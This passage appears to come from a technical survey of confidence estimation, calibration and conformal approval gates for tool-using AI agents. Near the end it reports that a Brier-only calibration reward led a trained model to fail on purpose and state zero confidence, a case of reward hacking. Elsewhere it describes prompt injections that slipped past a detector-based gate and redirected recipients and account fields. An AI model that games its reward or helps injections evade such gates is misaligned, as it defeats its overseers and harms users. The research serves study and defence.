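The averages use the best-scoring version of each method for each model and task set, a choice nobody could have made in advance. This raises the average for token probabilities most, because they had at least a dozen versions, while agreement on the outcome had one. Token probabilities still scored below self-assessment, which requires one extra reading.

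Agreement predicts success poorly when the agent makes the same mistake every time. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with each other, and the AUROC fell to 0.34. Comparing only which tools the agent calls ignores the details of each call, so paying the right company and paying the wrong one would count as agreement.

An agent also can't repeat a real-world action, such as paying a bill, just to check whether the results agree. It would have to repeat the run in a sandbox, or repeat only the decision about what to do next. Bouchard and Chauhan tried repeating only the next decision with GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks, keeping the earlier part of the run fixed, and the AUROC was at most 0.59. A gate could use this method most easily before an action, but it predicted success much less well than comparing whole runs.

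### Internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model's output will be correct. The developer trains it on examples with known outcomes and needs access to those activations, which rules out most commercial models. Once trained, a probe takes so little compute that it can run at every step.

A model's activations can contain information that its output lacks. Lin and colleagues cite studies in which activations indicated the type of an error, or early signs of an invented fact, before anything appeared in the text. In another study, small probes separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer. An agent could use that distinction to decide whether to ask the user about an unanswerable request, or to search or use a stronger model when its own model lacks the knowledge.

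Most of the evidence on probes comes from factual questions. Lin and colleagues found no paper in a collection of 120 that tested whether a probe trained on such questions also predicts which actions are correct during a long agent run. A separate search found one preprint that used probes to stop agent runs that were likely to fail. Of the five sources, probes have the least evidence for agents.

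### A separate assessor

Another model, or a second copy of the agent's model, can read the task and the agent's work and estimate the chance of success. Unlike the other methods, this one can look for new evidence, for example by opening files the agent never read. This costs more. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests on coding, an ordinary review cost 23 cents per task, and a review that searched for bugs cost 52 cents.

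Partway through a task, a second model may predict an agent's success better than the agent's own stated confidence does. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used GLM-5.1 to monitor the web searches of an older model, GLM-4.7, for signs of trouble such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through a run, the observer's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's stated confidence. By the end, the agent's stated confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the observer. This was a small test with one pair of models on one set of questions.

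Several assessors may also make the same mistake. Before any work began, the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those predictions were right, so a majority vote would have been no better. When the models reviewed finished work and looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

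Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code in about four files. For each attempt, a fresh copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the work, at three points during it and after it. The copy could read the code but not run it. The next table shows the average estimates, with the AUROC in brackets.

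| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 30%. A gate that accepted any work with an estimate of at least 70% would therefore have had a miss rate of 62%.

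Discrimination was also poor, and for all three models it was slightly better before the work than after it, although the assessor had less information beforehand. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and noted that the agent might not know the setting's exact name. After reading the finished code, it gave 82% because the logic looked sound, but the code failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution draws attention away from what makes the task hard. With 100 tasks, though, the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex overlap, at 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

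Agents' confidence estimates generally fell as the work went on. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Its confidence fell more in successful runs (46 percentage points) than in failed ones (38), so a gate that stopped runs after a sharp drop would have been more likely to stop the successful ones. Only Gemini 3 Pro's estimates became more informative, with the AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point.

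Asking the assessor to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, made its estimates match actual success rates more closely. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a short fix for a library catalogue failed after the ordinary assessor had given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting assessor gave it 25%, because it found that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

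A lower average estimate can come from better judgement or just from more pessimism. GPT-5.2-Codex just became more pessimistic, since its estimates fell by 11 points for correct work and 12 for incorrect work. Rescaling its ordinary estimates to fit known outcomes reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the search for bugs did. But the AUROC would still be about 0.58, so the rescaled estimates would be little more useful for a gate than the flat method's. For the other two models, estimates fell more for incorrect work than for correct work, by 18 points compared with 5 for Gemini and 16 compared with 8 for Claude. This suggests that the search found some real bugs, although neither difference is statistically significant.

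### Confidence at the end of a research task

Li and colleagues got much better results from agents that search the web. They gave five open-weight models (models whose developers publish the trained parameters) 646 questions from three benchmarks. Two, BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, have questions about facts that take persistent searching to find. The third, Humanity's Last Exam, has expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

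At the end of a run, the stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 across the models and benchmarks. It did better than every token-probability score in 14 of the 15 combinations. Halfway through the run, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even after 90% of the run. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

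The agents were still overconfident. In a set of runs of which 31% succeeded, their average stated confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end. Their final estimates ranked the runs well, but they were too high for a user to treat as probabilities of success.

The halfway figures come from the main experiment, in which the agent rated the chance that its next search would find something useful, rather than the chance that its final answer would be right. Li and colleagues repeated the test on one model with two prompts that did ask about the final answer, and the signals were again weak until shortly before the end.

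Their explanation is path switching, in which the agent gives up one line of search and tries another. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence was 60% when it switched to headmasters with a Nobel-winning pupil, and 55% when it combined the two clues. It then found Francis L. Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95% as it checked him. The early figures applied to searches it later abandoned, so they had little to do with the answer.

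Agents switched paths in 87% of BrowseComp runs, and did so 8.5 times per run on average. These are probably underestimates, because the software looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and missed about a quarter of the switches that human annotators found. For GLM-4.7, confidence just before the last switch predicted success with an AUROC of 0.49 on hard questions and 0.57 on easy ones. Five steps after the switch, the figures were 0.74 and 0.77. Difficulty alone can't explain the pattern, because the AUROC rose within each group. But the later measurements also come closer to the end of the run, when the agent may have had better evidence for other reasons. A gate can't use the finding directly, since nobody knows which switch is the last until the run is over.

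Li and colleagues then compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One interrupted the agent whenever its stated confidence fell below 80% and had it reconsider its plan. The other let the agent finish and, if its final confidence was below 90%, restarted the task with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, restarting produced more correct answers with both models they tried and on all three benchmarks, so they advise waiting until a run is complete. Timing may not explain the whole difference, since only the second method steers the agent away from an earlier answer, but confidence also predicted failure better at the end of a run than halfway through. At the end, a 90% threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed. Halfway through, it caught 96% of failures but flagged almost every run,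 and 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs.

An agent that only reads web pages can restart without harm, but restarting doesn't undo sent emails or money transfers. A confidence estimate made at the end of the task comes too late to prevent those actions, even if its AUROC is high. It could still protect the user if the agent did its reading and drafting first and left the consequential action, such as sending the report, until last.

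### Why the two studies differ

In one study of coding tasks, confidence estimated after the work distinguished success from failure barely better than chance, while Li and colleagues found good discrimination on research tasks. The type of task doesn't fully explain the difference, because coding agents can also produce informative confidence. When Li and colleagues tested three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the final AUROC was 0.79 to 0.87.

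Halfway through those tasks, the AUROC was already 0.66 to 0.78, higher than in the research tasks. The proposed reason is that commands change files, which makes an approach harder to abandon. Agents changed approach in half of the coding runs, compared with 87% of the BrowseComp runs. Most agents that handle someone's mail and payments also make changes as they work, so their confidence partway through may be more useful than the research results suggest, but neither study tested such agents.

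The two studies also differed in the question posed and in who answered it. Li and colleagues' agents rated their own runs and had seen the result of every search or command. Kaddour and colleagues' assessor saw only the finished code, not how the agent arrived at it, and couldn't run any tests. These limits make code much harder to judge. If they explain most of the gap, a gate should use the agent's own estimate, or the assessor should have the full record and a way to run tests.

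The range of difficulty may also matter, because a method can reach a high AUROC on a mixture of easy and very hard questions just by recognising the hard ones. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes confidence methods that match average accuracy but struggle to tell right from wrong answers to the same question. The decision to restart an agent depends on making that distinction, since it requires judging whether this particular attempt went wrong.

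Neither study collected both kinds of estimate on the same tasks, so we don't know how much each difference contributed. Newer models have also replaced all eight that the studies tested, and model size gives little guidance about what to expect from them. The largest model in Li and colleagues' study, Kimi K2.6, had the best AUROC halfway through, at 0.67, but among the other four, bigger models were not consistently better.

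### From single steps to a whole run

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step doesn't determine how likely an agent is to succeed over a whole run, because that also depends on whether errors tend to occur in the same runs. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and any error ruins the run. If errors are independent, the run succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they always occur together, it succeeds 99% of the time. If no run ever contains more than one error, it succeeds 80% of the time. When each step is only 90% reliable, the run succeeds about 12% of the time if errors are independent, but the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90% depending on how errors overlap.

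Errors tend to cluster in a few runs, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. More of the other runs are then error-free, so multiplying the steps' probabilities of success gives a figure that is too low. Lin and colleagues observed this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores over as many as 50 steps. For both models they tested, multiplying understated the share of error-free runs at every length beyond a few steps. The calculation also treats every error as final, so it would fall even further below the success rate of an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes.

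The exact probability that every step of a task succeeds is the product of each step's probability of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. But an agent often can't tell whether its earlier steps were right. Developers also have little data to estimate the probabilities for later steps, because few long runs remain free of errors.

In practice, overconfidence at each step can matter more than dependence between steps. An agent that states 88% confidence in steps that succeed 70% of the time is 18 points too high on each one. Over four independent steps, the stated figures multiply to 60% and the true ones to 24%, so the gap doubles to 36 points. Lin and colleagues found similar growth in chains of four questions, where a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.20 per question became 0.36 to 0.53 for the chain. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence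 shifted the result by 47 points, and the correlation shifted it by about 5.

Asking the agent directly for the probability that the whole run will succeed avoids the multiplication, but the estimates can be inaccurate. When Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B, a model from 2024, answer 300 questions by looking up articles, its estimates were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. These errors partly cancelled out when averaged over all steps, giving a moderate calibration error of 0.125. Rescaling all the estimates together reduced that error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and more accurate model, was overconfident from the start, by 25 points early on and 61 points later, although the later figure is based on only 13 estimates.

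Part of the reason is that longer runs are more likely to fail. Qwen2.5-32B got 77% of the questions right when it finished in three steps and 13% when it reached the limit of six, but its confidence didn't fall to match. A simple statistical model using only the step number had a calibration error of 0.046, much better than the agent's own estimates, though it could barely distinguish good runs from bad ones. A single threshold based on figures averaged over a whole run can therefore be too strict at the start and too lenient near the end, when an agent is more likely to be sending or submitting its work.

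### How often current models guess

Stated confidence is most useful when a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, and current models differ widely in how well they do this. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this ability with AA-Omniscience, a 6,000-question benchmark designed to penalise guessing (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, including those it declines to answer.

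In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions beyond its knowledge. In October, the rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can change quickly between one company's models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it had dropped from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra.

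A low rate doesn't prove good judgement, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The test also covers only facts, and an agent can know every fact it needs and still email the wrong person. But a gate that is triggered only when the model expresses doubt would stop far fewer mistakes with a model that usually guesses than with one that admits when it doesn't know. A developer who replaces the model inside an agent therefore needs to measure the new model's confidence before reusing the old threshold.

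## Choosing a threshold from past cases, with a statistical guarantee

The cost formula gives the right execution threshold only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, and most agents in the tests so far were overconfident. A developer can instead collect past cases, mark the right action in each, and choose the cutoff that would have worked on them. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this cutoff. It includes a small correction for the number of cases and guarantees a success rate on new cases that resemble the old ones, even if the confidence numbers are inaccurate.

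### Split conformal prediction with 99 cases

Suppose a developer has 99 past requests. For each request, the agent listed several candidate actions and its confidence in each, and a person marked the right one. The developer accepts a 10% chance that the shortlist will omit the right action.

1. Give each past case a score, which is 1 minus the agent's confidence in the right action.
2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.83.
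3. For a new request, keep every candidate action with a score of 0.83 or less, which means a confidence of at least 17%.
4. If one candidate remains, the agent does it. If several remain, it asks the user to choose. It also asks if none remain.

The cutoff is the 90th score because the new case brings the total to 100. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff. With n past cases and an error allowance of ε, the cutoff is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the cases could come in any order without changing the probabilities. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes this as the method's only requirement. "Split" means that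 the developer keeps these cases separate from any data used to train the model.

Suppose the user says "Tell Anna I'll be late", and the agent assigns a probability of 55% to her sister Anna, 35% to a colleague and 10% to her dentist. Two candidates pass the 17% cutoff, so the agent asks which Anna she means. If the probabilities were 70%, 15% and 15%, only the sister would pass and the agent would write to her, although 70% is below most of the thresholds in the cost examples. The rule depends on how plausible the alternatives are, as well as on the agent's confidence in its first choice.

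If the agent is overconfident, it often gives the right action very little confidence. The 90th score might then be 0.97, so every candidate with at least 3% would stay on the list. The guarantee would still hold, but the agent would ask the user more questions.

The 90% is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the developer might have collected. The true rate varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the developer could easily end up with 87%.

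### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced this method for language models that plan a robot's actions. In one example, a robot was told to put "the bowl" in a microwave, but there was a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability of each letter serves as the confidence in that option. Each letter is a single token, so options with longer descriptions don't get lower scores.

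Labeling the 400 calibration cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps. Ren and colleagues tightened the cutoff so that the target would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets, instead of only on average.

They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that assumes the model's confidence is accurate and adds options to the list, most likely first, until their total confidence reaches a set level. They tuned this level so that both methods chose equally good plans in simulation. The next table shows the results with real robots.

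| Task and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps where the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen tasks, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Across all the experiments, KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10% to 24% compared with the other methods, but in the sorting task it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, so it completed 76% of tasks when the target was 85%. The guarantee also depends on the person always answering correctly, so it wouldn't hold for a user who taps the first option without reading.

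With GPT-3.5 as the planner, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked a question in 86% of cases. GPT-3.5 tended to prefer options D and E whatever they contained, and calibration compensated by making the planner ask more often. To reduce the number of questions, *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planner to leave fewer options on the list, then calibrates it in the usual way.

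### Limiting harm from tool-using agents

KnowNo needs a short list of options and their probabilities, which many agents don't provide. *Black-Box Reliability Certification* has the agent answer several times and ranks the answers by how often they occur. Past cases then determine how many of the top answers to keep. This works with closed models but, like other methods based on repetition, is difficult to use when the answer is an action in the real world.

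Other work keeps the single proposed action and limits the harm from running it. The usual method is conformal risk control, which replaces "the right action is on the list" with any loss the developer chooses. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, applied it to agents that operate a phone. A trained model gives each proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the user sets a harm budget. The gate takes the highest risk threshold for which

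(harmful past actions that would have run + 1) / (number of past actions + 1) ≤ budget

With 999 past actions and a budget of 1%, the gate can use the most lenient threshold that would have let at most 9 harmful actions run. A second model examines each action above the threshold and decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or abort.

On 150 harmful phone tasks, CORA reached the right outcome 80% of the time, compared with 44% for the agent AutoGLM without the gate. But the harm rate was 4.4% with CORA and 3.6% for AutoGLM alone. An agent that gives up early also does little harm, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gate increased or reduced harm. On harmless tasks, the gate rarely stepped in unnecessarily (0.4%). On the public benchmark MobileRisk, it had a miss rate of 24% and a false-alarm rate of 54%.

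Feng, Du and colleagues describe a 1% budget as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but their formula divides by all proposed actions, including those the gate stops. If only a fifth of proposed actions run, up to 5% of those could be harmful within the budget. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) treats the total risk from the cases that go ahead and the risk per case as separate targets, each needing its own guarantee. KnowNo's kind of guarantee has the same problem. If an agent asks about 60% of requests and fails on 10% of all requests, with every failure among the 40% it handles alone, then a quarter of the actions it takes alone are wrong.

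### How many cases a guarantee needs

CASEL, the gate that chooses among six responses, has a rule that limits the average loss per directly executed action. The loss is 0 if the action was right and its consequence, from 0 to 1, if it was wrong. The developer lists K possible thresholds in advance and may use any that satisfies

observed loss + √(ln(K/δ) / (2n)) ≤ permitted loss

n is the number of past cases that the gate would have run directly at that threshold, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is false. The square root is the slack, which allows for luck in the sample. With 20 thresholds and δ = 0.1, the slack shrinks as n grows:

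| Directly executed cases | Slack |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.163 |
| 500 | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 0.023 |
| 26,500 | 0.010 |
| 106,000 | 0.005 |

Halving the slack takes four times as many cases. With 500 cases, the developer couldn't guarantee a loss below 0.05 even if the agent had made no mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues checked the rule in their simulation, using one random action from each of 40,000 new runs and repeating the test 20 times. With a permitted loss of 0.015 or more, the rule placed no restriction on the gate. At 0.014, it restricted the gate in every repetition, and 62% of actions ran directly, with a true average loss of 0.0035. Below that, the slack alone ruled out every threshold. With 160,000 runs, the rule could approve a threshold at a permitted loss of 0.009, and it did so at 0.008 in 8 of the 20 repetitions. The true loss never exceeded the permitted loss.

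At the 0.014 setting, the true loss was only a quarter of the limit, so the rule is very cautious. The simulation draws its past and future runs from the same source, so it meets the rule's assumptions by design. The check supports the mathematics and the code, but it can't show whether a real agent's future runs would be similar enough to its past ones.

Collecting enough data is a practical obstacle. An assistant that handled 20 tasks a day would take five and a half years to complete 40,000 runs, and someone would have to label the results. A developer would therefore have to pool records from many users, and the guarantee would apply to the average across those users.

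Other bounds need fewer cases. CASEL's rule uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for losses that vary as widely as possible, whereas a good gate's losses are nearly all zero. If each loss is either 0 or 1 and no past case failed, an exact calculation guarantees a loss below 0.01 with about 530 cases instead of 26,500, for the same K and δ. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared three bounds on 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. Hoeffding's inequality could certify 51 of them, and the best alternative could certify 80. All the certified combinations met their targets in the main test.

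No bound could certify the other 636, often because the models made too many mistakes. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the target error rate among those that pass is α, a gate must stop at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all outputs. For the coding agent that succeeded on 22% of its tasks, a 10% target would mean stopping at least 76% of its work. Even a perfect confidence score couldn't lower that minimum, because if 22 good results out of 100 pass, only two bad ones can pass with them without pushing the error rate above 10%.

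### An average can hide the dangerous cases

All these guarantees describe an average over many cases, and none gives the probability that a particular action is right. Suppose 80% of an assistant's tasks involve the calendar and 20% involve payments. If it gets 97.5% of the calendar tasks and 60% of the payment tasks right, its overall rate is 90%. A 90% guarantee therefore holds even though the assistant gets 40% of payment tasks wrong, for example by sending a user's rent to the wrong account.

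Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, found the same problem within single tool calls. For example, text from outside may properly influence the body of an email but shouldn't decide its recipient. In their data, fields that set a destination, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields could allow about 8% of destinations to be wrong. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet the gate let through every destination that an attacker had targeted.

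Rahman and colleagues' remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. This requires enough examples of each kind, because the lowest limit that can be guaranteed from n cases is 1/(n + 1). A 1% limit takes at least 99 cases, or about 300 for a guarantee that holds with 95% certainty. There were 145 to 531 destination fields per model, but at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials. They had to pool the credentials with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers the group and not the credentials alone. The rarest actions, which have the least data, are often the most harmful.

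Strict thresholds also prevent agents from completing some ordinary tasks. In replays of recorded runs with six models from 2024 and 2025, agents completed 35% of tasks with no defence. With the separate thresholds, they completed 10% when the gate rejected suspicious calls, and 25% when it could replace a suspicious value with a trusted one. The gate interfered with 31% of harmless fields.

### Steps that depend on each other

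Actions in the same run are not independent cases. Errors tend to cluster in a few runs, so 1,000 actions from 50 runs contain much less information than 1,000 actions from 1,000 different runs. Each action also changes what the agent sees next. Zhang and colleagues therefore take only one action from each run.

KnowNo treats a whole run as one case and scores it by the model's lowest confidence in any correct step. The robot can still apply the cutoff one step at a time, because the lowest confidence meets the cutoff exactly when the confidence in every correct step does.

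*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) also calibrates on whole runs, but it combines the risk scores of all the steps, so several moderate risks can add up to a high one. The paper compares this with calibrating on the final answer alone, in a simulation where searches and tools became less reliable partway through. At most 8% of runs were supposed to contain a failure and still be accepted by the gate. The actual share was 10.4% with the final-answer method and 1.3% with a fixed threshold for whole runs, and the gate intervened on 57% and 64% of runs respectively. Part of the difference arises because a run with a bad search counts as a failure even if the final answer looks fine. This definition is reasonable for an agent that acts during the run, since a wrong payment midway matters regardless of the final message.

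### Changed models, new tools and hostile inputs

A guarantee from past cases can fail when new cases differ from them. The difference might come from a model update, a new tool or a user with unusual habits. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers. On the new data, the models were wrong 40% to 84% of the time.

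Rahman and colleagues got better results when they moved thresholds between models and types of attack without recalibrating. Separate conformal thresholds for each kind of field stayed within a 2% limit in all eight conditions, while a single conformal threshold did so 58% of the time. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction did just as well, so the benefit came from separating the fields. With tools that weren't in the calibration data, the conformal correction did help. Separate thresholds stayed within the limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool set with the correction, and in 19 without it. These are good empirical results, but the statistical guarantee no longer applies once conditions differ from those used for calibration.

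Adding a margin for the size of a change can extend a guarantee to the changed conditions. In one of their tests, Opoku and Banahene estimated a typical margin of 67.5 percentage points. Added to the 8% target, it would allow about three quarters of runs to go wrong. The guarantee would then be worthless, even though the gate was working well, with an observed failure rate of 0.3% after the change. They recommend treating a large margin as a warning to stop more runs and collect new data.

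Attackers are harder to deal with than accidental change, because they can adapt to the gate. Rahman and colleagues tested prompt injections that their detector could not recognise by matching text. When they kept the threshold set on earlier attacks, the gate let through attackers' changes to 4.8% of all destination fields on average, and to 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the detector could barely tell good fields from bad, so the gate met its limit by interfering with 84% of harmless fields.

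The share of attacks in the data also matters. In these tests, attackers had targeted about nine in ten of the destination fields. In an ordinary mailbox, perhaps one message in 200 contains an attack, so a gate that let every attack through would meet a 1% limit with a violation rate of 0.5%. A meaningful limit for prompt injection therefore has to apply to attacked cases alone. Rahman and colleagues show how to set one by calibrating only on those cases.

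### What recalibration can restore

With labelled cases from the new conditions, the developer can repeat the calculation and get a new guarantee. A small number of cases may be enough. Zhang and colleagues cite a gate for search-based answers that worked poorly on new sources but recovered with 100 to 200 labelled cases. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, point to older statistical methods that give outcomes less weight as they age, so a system can adjust when a source's reliability changes.

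Frequent adjustment works best when change is gradual. As Rahman and colleagues made their detector steadily less reliable, violations with a fixed threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7%, but regular recalibration kept them between 0.1% and 0.5%. In Kotte's tests of gradual change, adjusting the threshold after each outcome cut missed targets from 15 out of 25 to 1. The same method didn't help with abrupt transfers between datasets, where 14 of 16 still missed the target. A stricter method missed none of the 16 because it held back any output it couldn't certify.

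That method requires knowing whether the outputs it held back were right. Kotte proves that no procedure that learns only from the outputs it releases can guarantee a limit under arbitrary change, unless it releases nothing. Someone therefore has to label some of an agent's blocked actions too. A user's answers to approval requests could provide those labels, if she reads the requests carefully.

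Periodic recalibration also leaves gaps between calibrations. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that updates its model every week and must keep faulty answers to at most 5% of those it releases. Their method updates its evidence after every answer. Its guarantee holds at all times, with a margin that shrinks as the hospital releases more answers, as long as the model's reliability doesn't change too quickly. It was the only one of the ten methods they compared that kept to its guarantee in every test without refusing to answer. But it relies on an automatic checker that judges each answer immediately, for example by comparing a dose with the permitted range. A mail assistant has no such checker for most of its actions, because they depend on what the user intended, such as which Anna she meant.

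## Training agents to report confidence truthfully

A developer whose agent is overconfident can adjust its confidence scores after it reports them or train it to report more accurate ones. The first method, post-hoc recalibration, uses past cases with known outcomes to convert each score into a new one without changing the agent. Training changes the agent, so it can also change which actions get high confidence.

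### Recalibrating a score after the fact

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to past scores and outcomes, and it doesn't need many cases because the curve has only two parameters. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never goes down as the score goes up. It can follow more complicated patterns but needs more data, because the height of each step is the success rate of the cases on that step. Suppose an agent's actions succeed 60% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 45% when it states 80%. Either method would turn new scores of 90% into about 60%, and 80% into about 45%.

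These methods use only the old score, so they can't distinguish between two actions that had the same score. They also normally keep the scores in the same order, which leaves AUROC unchanged, although isotonic regression can change it slightly by merging neighbouring scores into ties.

Better discrimination requires new information. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) built a calibrator that uses 48 features of a whole run, based on token probabilities and the run's structure. They include how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, its values at the start and end, and the number of steps. A logistic regression combines the features into one probability of success. The next table compares temperature scaling, a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling, with a version of the calibrator that drops unhelpful features. It gives the expected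 calibration error on three sets of questions, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Method | SimpleQA (facts) | GPQA (science) | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, last step | 0.101 (0.699) | 0.424 (0.614) | 0.686 (0.604) |
| The same, temperature-scaled | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
| Run-level calibrator | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

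On GPQA, rescaling removed two thirds of the calibration error but left the AUROC almost unchanged, while the extra features raised the AUROC by about 0.09. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibrator had a tiny calibration error but an AUROC of only 0.644. The agent fails most of those questions, so a calibrator can get a low error by assigning low confidence to nearly every run.

The calibrator did not always work on new kinds of tasks. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu fitted it to SimpleQA, it did well on another set of factual questions, but its error on GPQA was 0.304, three times that of a calibrator fitted to GPQA. It also scores finished runs, so, like other end-of-run estimates, it can protect the user only if the consequential action comes last.

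Prompting can help too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) cut the end-of-run calibration error on simulated household tasks from 0.306 to 0.109 just by having the agent keep a record of its earlier uncertainty.

### Rewards that favour honest confidence

Reinforcement learning gives a model a numerical reward for each attempt at a task and makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends only on success, stated confidence does not affect it, so training does not teach the model to report its confidence accurately. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards on small models and found that rewarding only success generally left them the most overconfident.

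A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. One example is the Brier reward:

1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true probability of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p. An agent with a 60% chance of success therefore expects 0.76 if it states 60%, 0.67 if it states 90%, and 0.60 if it states 100%.

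A reward of 1 − |c − Y| isn't proper, though it looks similar. The same agent would average 0.52 by stating 60% and 0.60 by stating 100%, so training would push it towards false certainty. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a diagnostic agent trained with another proper rule, which works like a bet. A confident right answer earns the largest reward, and a confident wrong answer brings the largest penalty.

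Under a proper scoring rule, an agent gets the best expected score by truthfully reporting its probability of success, p, but it can also change p. The expected Brier penalty for a truthful report is p(1 − p), which is zero when failure is certain, so an agent that fails on purpose and states 0% gets a perfect Brier reward. When Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy on easy maths questions was 0.03%, compared with 95% when they rewarded only correct answers.

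The usual remedy is to reward success as well as calibration, for a total reward of Y − w(c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, c is the stated confidence, and w is the weight on calibration. An honest agent with probability p of success has an expected reward of p − wp(1 − p), while one that fails on purpose and states 0% gets 0. Deliberate failure never earns more than honest effort when w is 1, but it does when w is 2 and p is below 50%.

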